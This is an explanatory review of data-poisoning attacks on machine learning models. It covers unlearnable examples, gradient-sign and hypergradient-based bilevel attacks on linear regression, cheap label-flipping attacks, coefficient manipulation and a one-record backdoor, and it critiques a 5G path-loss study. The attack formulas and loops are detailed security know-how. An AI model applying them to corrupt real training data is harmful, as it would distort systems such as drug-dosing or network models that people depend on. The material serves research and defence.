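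They tested this explanation by changing the labels to match the first network's predictions for the perturbed images. Accuracy on clean images rose from 6% to between 76% and 79%. In another test with corrected labels, they removed every image of a cat from the training set but kept images of another class that they had perturbed to look like cats. A network trained on this set could still recognise clean images of cats.

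The attack's effect also depends on which class the perturbations push images towards. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, pushing images away from their own class reduced accuracy from 67% to 37%, while pushing each class towards one particular wrong class reduced it to 1.45%. According to Fowl and colleagues, the first attack was likely weaker because it pushed images into only a few classes, so the patterns it added gave little information about the label.

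Adversarial training also uses perturbed inputs with their correct labels, but the defender keeps recomputing the perturbations as the model changes. This teaches the model to give the right answer everywhere near each input. A poisoned training set contains only one fixed version of each record, which the model can fit without learning anything about nearby inputs.

### Making data unlearnable

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) set out to let people publish photographs that nobody could use to train a model. They reversed the sign of the step so that each perturbation reduces the training loss. If the loss is already close to zero, training barely adjusts the weights. Their method alternates between training a network for a few steps and updating the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, it reduced clean accuracy from about 95% to 20%, or to 16% when all images in a class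 shared the same perturbation.

The same reversal has little effect on the one-feature regression. With ε = 0.1, an error-minimising step raises the slope to 1.03 and increases the clean MSE by less than half a percent. But the error on the altered records falls from 0.25 to 0.18, so testing the model on the tampered archive would make it look more accurate than it is.

Huang and colleagues also tried error-maximising perturbations, made separately for each image, but these did not stop the network from learning. This appears to contradict Fowl and colleagues' result. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, attribute the difference to the number of steps, which was 20 for Huang and colleagues and 250 for Fowl and colleagues. The steady improvement between 50 and 250 steps supports this explanation. Both results are also a reason not to judge a poison by how well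 it fools a finished model.

One explanation for both signs of the step is that the perturbations act as a shortcut, an easy clue that networks learn instead of the real content of the image. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a simple linear classifier to predict each image's label from its perturbation alone. It fitted 91.5% of the labels for one kind of error-maximising perturbation and 100% for the other kinds they tested, but only 49.9% for the clean images. Perturbations they generated artificially, without a surrogate model or optimisation, worked about as well as the optimised ones.

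Later tests have supported much of this account but not all of it. Liu and colleagues computed perturbations for CIFAR-10 in less than a minute using only a linear surrogate, and these reduced a network's accuracy from 92% to 13%. They also found that unlearnable data make networks behave more like linear models, judging by how much accuracy the networks lose under a gradient-sign attack. However, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, found an effective set of perturbations from which a linear classifier could fit only 40% of the labels. Perturbations that a linear model can classify are therefore sufficient for the attack but not necessary.

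Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also showed that a network with very low accuracy may still have learned a good deal. They kept the inner layers of a network trained on Fowl and colleagues' poisoned images and refitted only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy rose to 70%, compared with 36% when the inner layers were random. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that existing unlearnable examples lose their effect on pretrained networks.

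### What carries over to numerical labels

The reversal of direction also occurs in regression. A dog that looks like a cat but keeps the label "dog" corresponds to a phone user who seems to be ten metres further away but keeps the old path loss. In both cases, the model learns to associate the new features with the old label, so it makes the opposite mistake on clean data.

The effect may not be as large in regression as in classification. A small change to an image's pixels can change a classifier's prediction from dog to cat, a completely different label. In a linear regression, the step shifts the prediction by ε‖w‖₁, so the mismatch between features and label can be no larger than that. A deep network that predicts a number from an image may have much steeper slopes, and the mismatch could then be large. In tables with a few dozen columns, an attacker can usually shift predictions less.

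Simple calculations can also mislead in the other direction. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* proves for a simple two-class problem that a classifier can keep perfect accuracy on clean data after training on data perturbed by an arbitrarily strong adversary. The paper warns that this does not hold for CIFAR-10. The result also does not carry over to regression, because a classifier that uses only the sign of its output still works when all its weights are too small, as long as their proportions are right, but a regression model with such weights predicts the wrong values.

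Shortcuts can exist in regression, but they need a different kind of clue. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives the weight that least squares assigns to a feature added to an existing linear model. For a feature unrelated to the others, it comes to

weight = covariance of the feature with the residuals / variance of the feature

An attacker can therefore do more damage by putting information about the label in a column that varies little in clean data. Suppose the attacker changes only an irrelevant column with a standard deviation of 0.1, moving each value up or down by 0.1 according to the sign of the residual. In the one-feature example above, the column receives a weight of about 2, and the clean MSE rises by 16%. If the column had a standard deviation of 1, the same change would raise the MSE by only 0.6%. This perturbation reveals only whether the label is above or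 below the original prediction, whereas one that identifies a class reveals the whole label.

Direct tests with numerical labels are scarce. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained a network on four tasks at once, including estimating the distance to objects in a scene. Unlearnable examples did little harm to any of the tasks. Ye and colleagues argue that shortcuts based on classes suit only classification, and that the shortcuts for different tasks conflict. But the perturbations also failed on the classification task in the same network, so the numerical labels cannot be the only reason. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) found that even when both tasks are classification, perturbations computed with one set of class labels did not protect the images from a model trained with another set.

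Regression and classification also seem to differ when the attacker alters only part of the data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* describes existing methods as effective only if the whole training set is perturbed. Huang and colleagues trained a network on 80% unlearnable and 20% clean images. It reached 87% accuracy, compared with 84% on the clean images alone, so the altered images added little but did no harm. Liu and colleagues explain that clean and perturbed images move the weights in almost unrelated directions, so the network can learn from both without much conflict.

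A linear regression cannot do this, because it has to fit all the records with a single set of weights. With twenty useful features, a directed step on half the records raises the clean MSE by 19%. The other half would be enough to fit the model correctly, so the victim would do better to discard the altered records. A large neural network used for regression may behave more like the image classifiers, particularly if it can distinguish the altered records from the clean ones.

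None of the gradient-sign steps above accounts for retraining. To account for it exactly, the attacker would have to follow the effect of each change through all of training, which is intractable for deep networks. This is partly why Fowl and colleagues chose their method. For regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues address the exact problem directly with hypergradients, which measure how changing a training record affects the retrained model's error.

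## How are poisoned records computed when retraining is taken into account?

An attacker who accounts for retraining looks for the records that would make the next model worst on clean data. This is one optimisation problem with another inside it:

choose poisoned records that maximise E(θ\*), the error on clean data,

where θ\* minimises the training loss on the clean and poisoned records together

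Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, which in a linear model are the weights and the intercept. Researchers call this a bilevel, or two-level, problem. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a game in which the attacker moves first and the model responds. The attacker can only reach values of θ\* that some permitted set of poisoned records would produce. These records count toward the training loss but not the clean error, because the attacker wants to spoil predictions for other people's data.

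### One added record

For least squares, the effect of a single added record has an exact formula. Li, Lai and Cui, in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, use it as the starting point for their attacks. If θ holds the clean parameters, X is the table of clean features and A is the inverse of XᵀX, then adding a record with features x₀ and label y₀ changes the parameters by

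A x₀ (y₀ − x₀·θ) / (1 + x₀·A x₀)

The bracketed term in the numerator is the difference between the record's label and the clean model's prediction. The quantity A shrinks as the data set grows, so a single record matters less.

Suppose there are 100 clean records with one feature, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The clean line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and its MSE is 0.25. The attacker adds a record with a feature of 3 and a label of −3. The clean line predicts 3 there, so the gap is −6. To let the formula handle the intercept as well, x₀ becomes (1, 3), with a constant 1 in front, and x₀·A x₀ is (1 + 9) / 100 = 0.1. The changes are

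slope: 3 · (−6) / 100 / 1.1 ≈ −0.164

intercept: 1 · (−6) / 100 / 1.1 ≈ −0.055

The added record, which makes up 1% of the training set, raises the MSE on the clean records by 0.164² + 0.055² ≈ 0.030, or 12%. In the one-feature example of the previous section, moving all the records by 0.1 in the error-maximising direction raised the MSE by only 1%.

However, the two attackers work under very different limits. The added record lies 12 standard deviations of the noise from the clean line, so it would be obvious in a plot of the data. An attacker who can add such records does not need many. A second identical record raises the increase in MSE from 12% to 40%, and five raise it to 160%, because the changes to the line nearly add up and the increase in MSE depends on the square of the total change.

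### The hypergradient of a linear model

With several poisoned records, the best position for each depends on where the others are. Attackers therefore usually improve the records step by step, and the hypergradient gives the direction of each step.

For a linear model, it follows from the fact that training stops where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Give every record a constant 1 as an extra feature, so that θ includes the intercept, and write rᵢ for the residual θ·xᵢ − yᵢ. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared residuals plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², which discourages large weights, and least squares is the case λ = 0. (Most versions leave the intercept out of the penalty, which changes one entry of the matrix H below.) At the minimum,

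Σ rᵢxᵢ + λθ = 0

Now the attacker changes the features of one poisoned record by a small amount dx₀. The record's own term in the sum changes by r₀dx₀ + (θ·dx₀)x₀. The learner responds with a change dθ in the parameters, which alters every residual and changes the left-hand side by H dθ, where H = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI. The total must still be zero after retraining, so

H dθ = −[r₀dx₀ + (θ·dx₀)x₀]

This equation gives the retrained parameters without any retraining. Let G be the gradient of the clean error with respect to θ, and let u = H⁻¹G. The hypergradients for the record's features and label are then

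features: −[r₀u + (u·x₀)θ]

label: u·x₀

The attacker ignores the entry for the constant 1, which cannot change. For LASSO, a variant of linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, the same formulas apply to the nonzero weights, with λ left out of H.

With the added record at (3, −3), the clean MSE rises at a rate of about 0.025 per unit increase in the record's feature and about 0.010 per unit decrease in its label. Both changes move the record further from the clean line.

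Jagielski and colleagues derive the same gradient in matrix form and use it to explain how poisoned records move. If the attacker measures clean error on the n clean training records, and the poisoned ones are few, the label's hypergradient is roughly

(2/n) · (poisoned model's prediction at x₀ − clean model's prediction at x₀)

The attack therefore moves the label in the direction the poisoned line has already shifted from the clean one, which pulls the line further that way. Jagielski and colleagues also shorten the formula for the features, but the short version holds only if the poisoned record's label lies on the clean line, where an attacker would not normally put it.

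The label formula also shows why attackers start with records whose labels are badly wrong. If they started with the unaltered training set and measured the error on that same set, the two lines would coincide and every hypergradient would be zero, because the clean parameters already minimise that error.

### How its sign differs from the gradient-sign step

An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε can use the sign of the hypergradient, just as FGSM uses the sign of the ordinary gradient. Both methods move every feature by ε, but the direction often differs between them.

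Suppose the attacker has already flattened a line through the origin from a slope of 1 to 0.9, and is now adjusting a record with a feature of 2 and a label of 2.2. The line predicts 1.8, which is too low, so the error-maximising step lowers the feature to make the prediction even lower. But at 1.9, the record would pull the retrained line back up towards the true slope. The hypergradient points towards a higher feature instead, because at 2.1 the record supports a flatter line and, being further out, has more influence on it.

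In the large-sample example with one feature, about 35% of records move in opposite directions under the two rules. The table compares the damage when the attacker alters every record, using ε = 0.1.

| Step | Rise in clean MSE after retraining |
|---|---|
| Error-maximising step | 1% |
| Sign of the hypergradient, starting from a slightly wrong slope | 3% |
| Sign of the hypergradient, starting from a slightly wrong intercept | 4% |

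The last row shows the directed step from the previous section. If the features are centred and only the intercept is wrong, the r₀ term drops out of the hypergradient, and the rest has the same sign pattern for every record. The directed step does more damage here than the error-maximising one because it happens to match the hypergradient. These figures are still small compared with the effect of a few extreme records, so knowing about retraining does not make up for a tight limit on ε.

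### The attack loop

The standard attack on linear models, in the form that Jagielski and colleagues give, repeats a short cycle:

1. Copy some training records at random and give the copies false labels.
2. Train the model on the clean and poisoned records together.
3. Compute the hypergradient for one poisoned record and search along it for the position with the highest clean error. Bring any value that leaves the permitted range back to the limit.
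4. Retrain the model and go on to the next poisoned record.
5. After the last record, start again with the first, and stop when a full pass no longer changes the clean error noticeably.

The loop stops when no small change to the poisoned records would improve the attacker's objective, but these may not be the best records overall. Different starting labels can lead to very different results.

### Neural networks

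The formula above requires the exact minimum of the training loss, which neural networks rarely reach. It also requires solving a system of equations with one unknown per parameter. Müller and colleagues point out that the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and even small networks in common use have a few million.

The alternative is to follow the training process itself, which researchers call unrolling. Gradient descent updates the parameters T times by the rule

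θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where L is the training loss and η the learning rate. The poisoned record affects L at every update. After the last one, the attacker computes a, the gradient of the clean error with respect to the final parameters, and then works backwards through the updates. At each one, the attacker adds

−η · (derivative of ∇L(θₜ) with respect to x₀)ᵀ a

to the hypergradient, and then replaces a with a − η∇²L(θₜ)a. The new a measures how much a small change in the parameters at that earlier point would have changed the final error. For a linear model trained until it converges, the sum approaches the result of the formula with H⁻¹.

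The backward pass needs the parameters from every update, and storing them all takes too much memory. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) avoided this by running the updates in reverse and recovering each earlier set of parameters from the next. This works only if training changes the parameters smoothly. Their poisoning attack was the first computed directly on neural networks, without a simpler surrogate, but they tested it on classifiers for spam, malware and handwritten digits rather than on regression models. Müller and colleagues took these first results as a sign that deep networks resist availability attacks better than simpler models do.

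Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use unrolling for regression. They replace some clean training records with poisoned ones, so the training set stays the same size, and adjust all the poisoned records together instead of one at a time. After every adjustment, they reset the model's parameters and train it again, so each step takes a lot of computation. Others look for approximations that need less computation. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, lists MetaPoison as a version of the two-level attack that scales to larger networks, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses approximate hypergradients to poison image classifiers.

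### From malware filters to house prices

The two-level attack on linear models came from computer security. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) studied programs that detect malicious PDF files, using LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, which combines the two, to decide which features of a file matter. With less than 5% poisoned records, they could make LASSO's choice of features almost random. They attacked linear regressions fitted with squared error, but the labels were classes, so the attack adjusted only the features.

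Jagielski and colleagues adapted this attack to numerical labels in 2018 and described their study as the first on poisoning linear regression. However, *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) reports that Mei and Zhu had already applied a two-level attack to linear regression in 2015, though with a different aim. Mei and Zhu's attacker sought the smallest changes to the training set that would make the model learn chosen weights.

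Jagielski and colleagues varied three parts of the earlier attack. With labels scaled to between 0 and 1, they started each poisoned record with its label y changed to either 1 − y or 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1. They adjusted either the features alone or both the features and the label. They measured the clean error on either the clean training records or a separate validation set.

"Manipulating Machine Learning: Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures for Regression Learning" uses three data sets: warfarin doses for 5,700 patients, interest rates on 887,383 loans, and the sale prices of 1,460 houses. It takes 1,400 records from each, uses a third of them for training, and varies the poisoned share from 4% to 20%. The table shows the results for LASSO on house prices. The first row is the paper's adaptation of the attack by Xiao and colleagues.

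| Starting label | Attacker adjusts | Clean error measured on | MSE at 12% poison | MSE at 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y | Features | Training records | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | Features | Training records | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | Features and label | Training records | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | Features and label | Training records | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | Features and label | Validation set | 0.369 | 0.369 |

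The best attack produced an MSE of 0.369, 6.83 times that of the adapted attack. The poisoned model is less accurate than one that always predicts 0.5, whose MSE cannot exceed 0.25 because the labels lie between 0 and 1.

Jagielski and colleagues credit much of the gain to adjusting the labels. The table supports this only in part, because adjusting the labels made almost no difference at 20% poison when the attacker measured error on the training records. The large jump came when the attacker measured error on the validation set instead, and the table has no row that combines the validation set with fixed labels. The jump probably occurred because the house data have 275 features after preprocessing and fewer than 500 training records. A model can fit so few records closely and still predict new houses badly, which makes training error a poor guide for the attacker.

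The factor of 6.83 is also the best case. For LASSO on the loan data at 20% poison, the best attack reached an MSE of 0.0376, about 39% higher than the adapted attack's 0.027. Jagielski and colleagues noticed that attacks were less effective on the loan data, which a linear model fits poorly even without poison. They suggest that poisoned records can be further from the clean records when the clean records lie close to a line.

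The attacks raised the MSE by a factor of up to 155.7 compared with the unpoisoned model, and by a factor of about 60 for ridge regression on house prices. These figures come from the variant of the attack that did best on each model and data set, so an attacker who had to choose a variant in advance might do less well.

In the warfarin data, 20% poison changed the dose LASSO predicted by at least 93% for three quarters of patients, at least 139% for half, and at least 359% for one in ten. Jagielski and colleagues call some of these figures averages, but their table lists them as quantiles, so each is the minimum change for its group. At 8% poison, the predicted dose still changed by at least 75% for half of the patients.

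The attack also worked with substitute data. On the warfarin and loan data, poison computed on a substitute set did between 3% and 30% more damage than poison computed on the real training set. On house prices, it did 78% more damage to LASSO but only about half as much damage to ridge regression.

### Cheaper attacks

The optimised attack took between 160 and 408 seconds in the cases where Jagielski and colleagues report times. They noticed that its records tended to have features close to 0 or 1, the limits of the permitted range, so they built a much faster attack called StatP. StatP draws records from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data and rounds each feature to 0 or 1. It then queries the victim's model and sets each label to the extreme farther from the model's prediction. This takes a tenth of a second or less. StatP was usually weaker than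 the optimised attack, but for LASSO on the loan data it did 11% better.

StatP fails against more flexible models. Müller and colleagues added 10% StatP records to a neural network's training data, and the MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Real records seldom lie in the corners, so the network, unlike a straight line, can fit the poison there without changing its predictions elsewhere.

Müller and colleagues designed an attack called Flip to poison nonlinear models by placing false labels where the real records are. Flip starts from a substitute data set and picks the records whose labels are closest to either end of the permitted range. It keeps their features and moves each label to the opposite end. Even a flexible model is then trained on contradictory labels for nearly identical inputs. Flip uses no gradient and does not query the model.

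Müller and colleagues tested Flip on 26 data sets and seven kinds of model, three of them nonlinear. With 4% poison, the MSE of most models doubled. The exceptions were Huber regression and support vector regression, which both give less weight to large residuals than squared error does. On the warfarin data, 2% poison raised the median of the models' mean absolute errors from 8.49 to 11.07 and cut the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose by about a fifth. Huber regression's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. They did not compare Flip with unrolled hypergradients on the nonlinear models, so it is unclear how much a gradient would have strengthened the attack.

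An attacker may also be limited to small label changes. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) studies an attacker who changes only the labels of real records, with a limit on the total change. In tests with 100 training records, poisoned labels optimised on one clean set also raised the error on a second set not used in the optimisation.

### Counting the poison as damage

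Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, changed the outer problem. Their attack, Nopt, tries to increase the dispersion of the training set, meaning how widely its records scatter around the fitted line. It maximises

| training loss with poison / training loss without poison − size with poison / size without poison |

This quantity is zero if the added records scatter as much as the clean ones. The rest of the attack uses the same hypergradient and loop as Jagielski and colleagues' attack. Nopt produced an MSE between 1.1 and 4.2 times that of the earlier attack in tests with 20% poison on four data sets and four kinds of linear model.

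However, Nopt's objective includes the errors on the poisoned records themselves, and Wen and colleagues appear to measure the resulting MSE on the poisoned training set too. This can be misleading. Adding the record at (3, −3) raises the MSE on clean records only from 0.25 to 0.28, but the MSE on all 101 training records rises to 0.57 because the poisoned record itself has a large residual. A record can therefore raise the training MSE substantially while hardly changing the predictions on clean records. The comparison shows that Nopt scatters the training data more, but not that it makes a model worse for its users.

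### Moving one coefficient or planting a trigger

Some attackers care less about prediction error than about the conclusions people draw from the model's weights. An analyst may read a large weight as evidence that a feature matters, and a change of sign reverses the feature's apparent effect. Li and colleagues look for the single added record that moves one chosen weight as far as possible, given a limit on the record's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its features and label.

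The problem has an exact solution. After a change of variables, the best record comes from one eigenvector of a matrix that depends only on the clean data and the limit. The attacker therefore doesn't need to choose a step size or retrain repeatedly, and can't get stuck at a local optimum. In the example with 100 records, the best record of the same length as (3, −3) lies at about (3.8, −1.8). It lowers the slope by 0.19, compared with 0.16 for (3, −3).

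Li and colleagues tested the method on 536 daily returns of the Istanbul Stock Exchange, which they predicted from seven other stock indices. One added record changed the weight of the chosen index far more than the best of 10,000 random records of the same length did. It also changed some of the other weights considerably, so they developed a second method that keeps those changes small.

Such a record may stand out, but the attacker can split it up. For a model without an intercept, K copies, each scaled down by a factor of √K, have exactly the same effect on the weights as the original. The record at (3, −3) becomes 16 records at (0.75, −0.75), each only three standard deviations of the noise from the line. If the model has an intercept, the copies lower the slope by 0.14, slightly less than the original does, but they shift the line down more, and the clean MSE rises by 23% instead of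 12%. Splitting the record raises the poisoning fraction from 1% to 14%.

Li and colleagues also consider an attacker who can alter the existing features. If the permitted change is at least as large as the smallest singular value of the feature table, the attacker can make a weight as large as they like. This singular value is close to zero when one column nearly duplicates another, so redundant columns make the weights easy to manipulate.

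One poisoned record can also be enough to plant a backdoor, as *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression and a common type of neural network. The attacker chooses a random direction, which in a table with many features is likely to be almost perpendicular to every clean record. The poisoned record lies far out in that direction and has the highest label the model can give. Training on it leaves the model with a small weight along that direction, and the attacker can then trigger the backdoor by adding a large enough multiple of the record to a later input.

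For linear regression, the attacker must know the size of the training set, bounds on the inputs and outputs, and the training method, and must be able to query the finished model. The attacker does not need to see any training records. If the clean data do not vary in the chosen direction, a linear model's predictions for clean inputs do not change. Peinemann and colleagues did not examine whether a check of the data would detect the poisoned record.

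### How close the attacks come to the optimum

Gradient attacks find effective poisoned records but don't show how much more damage the best possible records would do. One alternative is to write the learner's optimality conditions as constraints and solve the whole problem with a general-purpose optimisation solver. Moreira Costa and colleagues report that Suvak and colleagues did this for linear regression in 2026 and caused more damage than an earlier benchmark attack.

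Guedes-Ayala and colleagues used the same idea for categorical features, such as the neighbourhood of a house. Models usually store a category as a set of columns with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Earlier attacks treated these columns as ordinary numbers and rounded them at the end, which can undo much of the optimisation. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues instead chose the categories explicitly and obtained a higher MSE than the earlier benchmark on both of their data sets. But they could find a provably best attack only for toy examples, and used an approximate method for the rest. Moreira Costa and colleagues had the same difficulty with logistic regression, a related model for two classes.

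For one special kind of regression, the optimal attack can be computed exactly for one poisoned record and approximated closely for several. Some databases fit a straight line to the sorted list of their keys to predict each key's position in the list. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies an attacker who inserts keys to spoil this fit. Each inserted key pushes all later keys one place down the list, so it changes many labels at once. The paper proves that the most harmful single key is always directly next to a legitimate one. Inserting several keys one at a time, choosing the most harmful key at each step, is not always optimal, but it comes close. Over 3,000 test cases, an upper bound on the MSE that any attack could cause was on average 3% above the MSE from this method, and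 never more than 25% above it. As with Nopt, that MSE includes the errors on the poisoned keys.

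## What did the test on simulated 5G data find?

Legashev and colleagues applied the gradient-sign step to a regression model on tabular data and called the attack poisoning. The model's MSE rose by 33% and its R² fell from 0.80 to 0.72. Their paper, posted on 1 May 2025, still seems to be the closest thing to a direct test of gradient-sign poisoning on tabular data, but they do not make clear whether they retrained the model on the altered records.

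### The simulated network

The data come from DeepMIMO, a program that simulates wireless channels by tracing radio paths as they bounce off buildings. The scenario is an outdoor area in central Boston. One base station, 15 metres above the street, transmits at 28 gigahertz to 965,090 simulated users spaced 37 centimetres apart in two grids. Each path can reflect up to four times.

The final data set has 105,842 records. Of these, 40,387 are for users with a clear line of sight to the base station. The other 65,455 are for users behind buildings, whom the signal reaches only by reflection.

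The model predicts the label, path loss in decibels, from eleven features: two coordinates, the distance, four angles of departure and arrival, the signal's phase, the received power, the arrival time, and a line-of-sight flag. Path loss is essentially the logarithm of the ratio between transmitted and received power, so the received power nearly determines the label. A linear model can't compute this logarithm, which may be why its R² was only 0.80.

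Legashev and colleagues used 40% of the records (about 42,300) for training, another 40% for poisoning, and the remaining 20% (about 21,200) for testing. All three parts cover the same few streets, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model or the attack would work in another city.

### The attack and its settings

They fitted a linear regression by least squares, then copied its weights and intercept into a neural network with a single linear layer, built in PyTorch, a library that computes gradients automatically. They did this, they explain, because gradient descent would otherwise stop at a local extremum. But a linear model with squared error has no local minimum worse than the best one. A more likely problem is that the columns have very different scales, which makes gradient descent extremely slow.

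The attack that produced the main result "maximised" the sign of the gradient to raise the predicted path loss. This probably refers to the directed step, which pushes all predictions the same way, but it could mean that the attack set every sign to +1 and so raised every feature. In both cases, every altered record changes by the same amount.

The researchers tried four values of ε, printed as 1⁻¹⁰, 1⁻⁹, 1⁻⁸ and 1⁻⁷. They must have meant 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷, since 1 to any power is 1. They also altered different fractions of the data: 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 95% and 99.999%. The table gives their results for an ε of 10⁻¹⁰ with 99.999% of the data altered.

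| Scenario | MSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 38.51 | 0.80 |
| Gradient-sign attack | 51.40 | 0.72 |
| After a detector removed suspicious records | 37.55 | 0.80 |

The square root of the MSE, a rough measure of the typical error, rose from 6.2 to 7.2 decibels.

At an ε of 10⁻⁷, the error rose so sharply that Legashev and colleagues thought an operator would take it for an anomaly. They settled on 10⁻¹⁰, the smallest value they tried, so their results don't show how small ε can be before the damage disappears. They report that other configurations hardly changed the metrics. That can't be true of the large values of ε, so they presumably mean the smaller fractions of altered records. A fraction of 0.99999 is effectively the whole set, leaving at most one of the 42,300 records unaltered.

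### Checking the numbers

If the MSE and R² come from the same test set, a 33% increase in MSE should lower an R² of 0.80 to 0.73, slightly above the reported 0.72. Rounding could explain the difference, because the original table gives the first R² as 0.8, and an exact value of 0.79 would fall to 0.72. The abstract's "10%" fall in R² is the drop of 0.08 divided by 0.80.

The abstract also describes both changes as averages, but Legashev and colleagues don't report what they averaged over or how much the results varied between runs.

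Another problem is the printed formula for the attack:

x′ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The formula is missing the original x. Taken literally, it would replace every feature with +ε, −ε or 0, erasing the distances, angles and coordinates. The resulting records would be too similar for an already trained model to reach an R² anywhere near 0.72, and a model trained on them would learn almost nothing about path loss. The code therefore almost certainly added the step to the original record, as the standard formula does.

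### How a change of 10⁻¹⁰ could matter

An ε of 10⁻¹⁰ could have a measurable effect only if the features were still in their original units rather than rescaled to similar ranges. The table compares ε with rough values for a user 100 metres from the base station. The received power is calculated for a station that transmits one watt with nothing blocking the signal.

| Feature | Rough value | ε divided by that value |
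|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100 metres | 10⁻¹² |
| Arrival time | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ seconds | 0.0003 |
| Received power | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ watts | 1.4 |
| Line-of-sight flag | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

Only the power column changes by a meaningful amount, and there ε is larger than the value itself. If the attack shifted every prediction equally, the shift was the square root of 51.40 − 38.51, or about 3.6 decibels. Arrival time can't explain a shift of that size, because its weight would have to be so large that 100 extra metres of travel added about 12,000 decibels to the predicted loss.

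The attack therefore probably subtracted a constant from the received power, as a badly calibrated power meter would. For a linear model, the gradient then determines only whether to add or subtract the constant.

### Was the model retrained?

Some of the paper's wording suggests that the attack was poisoning. Legashev and colleagues define poisoning as mixing altered records into the training data, set aside a separate sample for it, and describe the attack as poisoning source data for training. But they also describe the ε sweep as a test of the "trained linear regression model" and illustrate the attack with altered records from the test set, which suggests evasion. The wording isn't a reliable guide, since the description of the attack scenario also mentions generative adversarial networks, which the gradient-sign step doesn't use.

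The two metrics aren't enough to answer the question. The next table assumes that the attack changed every record so that the original model's predictions rose by 3.6 decibels, and that the errors averaged zero before the attack.

| Model | Test records | MSE | Average error (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean records | Altered | 51.40 | +3.6 |
| Trained on altered records | Clean | 51.40 | −3.6 |
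| Trained on altered records | Altered | 38.51 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same MSE and R² but opposite consequences. If the attacker altered the inputs of a finished model, the model overestimates path loss, as Legashev and colleagues intended. If the model was retrained, it underestimates path loss, and the network may keep users on a connection that is too weak. Legashev and colleagues don't report the average signed error, which would have shown which of these happened.

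The results for different fractions offer a clue, because altering inputs to a finished model does damage in proportion to the share altered. Altering 95% should therefore do nearly as much harm as altering 99.999%. When the model is retrained on altered data, the damage can follow a very different pattern. The last column below uses the directed-step formula from the section on what a model learns. It assumes that ε is ten times the standard deviation of the power column and that power is unrelated to the other features.

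| Fraction altered | MSE if only the test inputs are altered | MSE on clean data after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41.1 | 38.6 |
| 0.4 | 43.7 | 38.6 |
| 0.6 | 46.2 | 38.6 |
| 0.8 | 48.8 | 38.7 |
| 0.95 | 50.8 | 39.0 |
| 0.99999 | 51.4 | 51.4 |

After retraining, the attack adds about 30 times as much error at a poisoned fraction of 0.99999 as at 0.95. With 5% of the records intact, the power values fall into two widely separated groups with similar path losses. The model therefore learns to give power almost no weight, and the other features make up for most of the lost information. With no intact records, the model keeps its weight on power and only its intercept shifts.

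This matches the report that smaller fractions made little difference. It is also the best evidence that Legashev and colleagues did retrain the model, and it suggests that they used only the poisoned sample. If they had added that sample to the clean training set, the altered share could not have exceeded 50%, and there would have been no jump at the end.

The evidence is still weak. The paper doesn't give the metrics for the smaller fractions, and the jump depends on the assumed size of the push, ε. If ε equaled one standard deviation of the power column, altering 95% of the records would do 82% of the full damage.

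### How well the detectors worked

Legashev and colleagues also trained three classifiers, each combining many decision trees, to tell altered records from normal ones. The test used an ε of 10⁻¹⁰ and a fraction of 0.6, with equal numbers of altered and normal records for training. Precision is the share of flagged records that were altered, recall is the share of altered records that the classifier flagged, and F1 combines the two.

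| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| XGBoost | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| CatBoost | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.970 |

These scores show that a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same attack can easily recognise the altered records. A defender could produce such examples by attacking their own model, but would have to guess the attacker's ε and choice of features. The study doesn't test the classifiers on any other attack.

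High scores on balanced data can also be misleading when poison is rare. LightGBM's figures imply it wrongly flags about 1.6% of normal records. In a data set of 100,000 records with 1% poison, it would flag about 980 poisoned records and about 1,600 normal ones.

After the detector removed the suspicious records, 5,029 remained, and the regression model's MSE on them was 37.55. Legashev and colleagues conclude that filtering restores the model's original accuracy. They list this result under an altered fraction of 0.99999, but the 5,029 records must have come from a mixture with many more clean ones. At 0.99999, almost every record is altered, and a detector that catches 98% of altered records would leave only about 2,100, even if they ran it on the entire data set.

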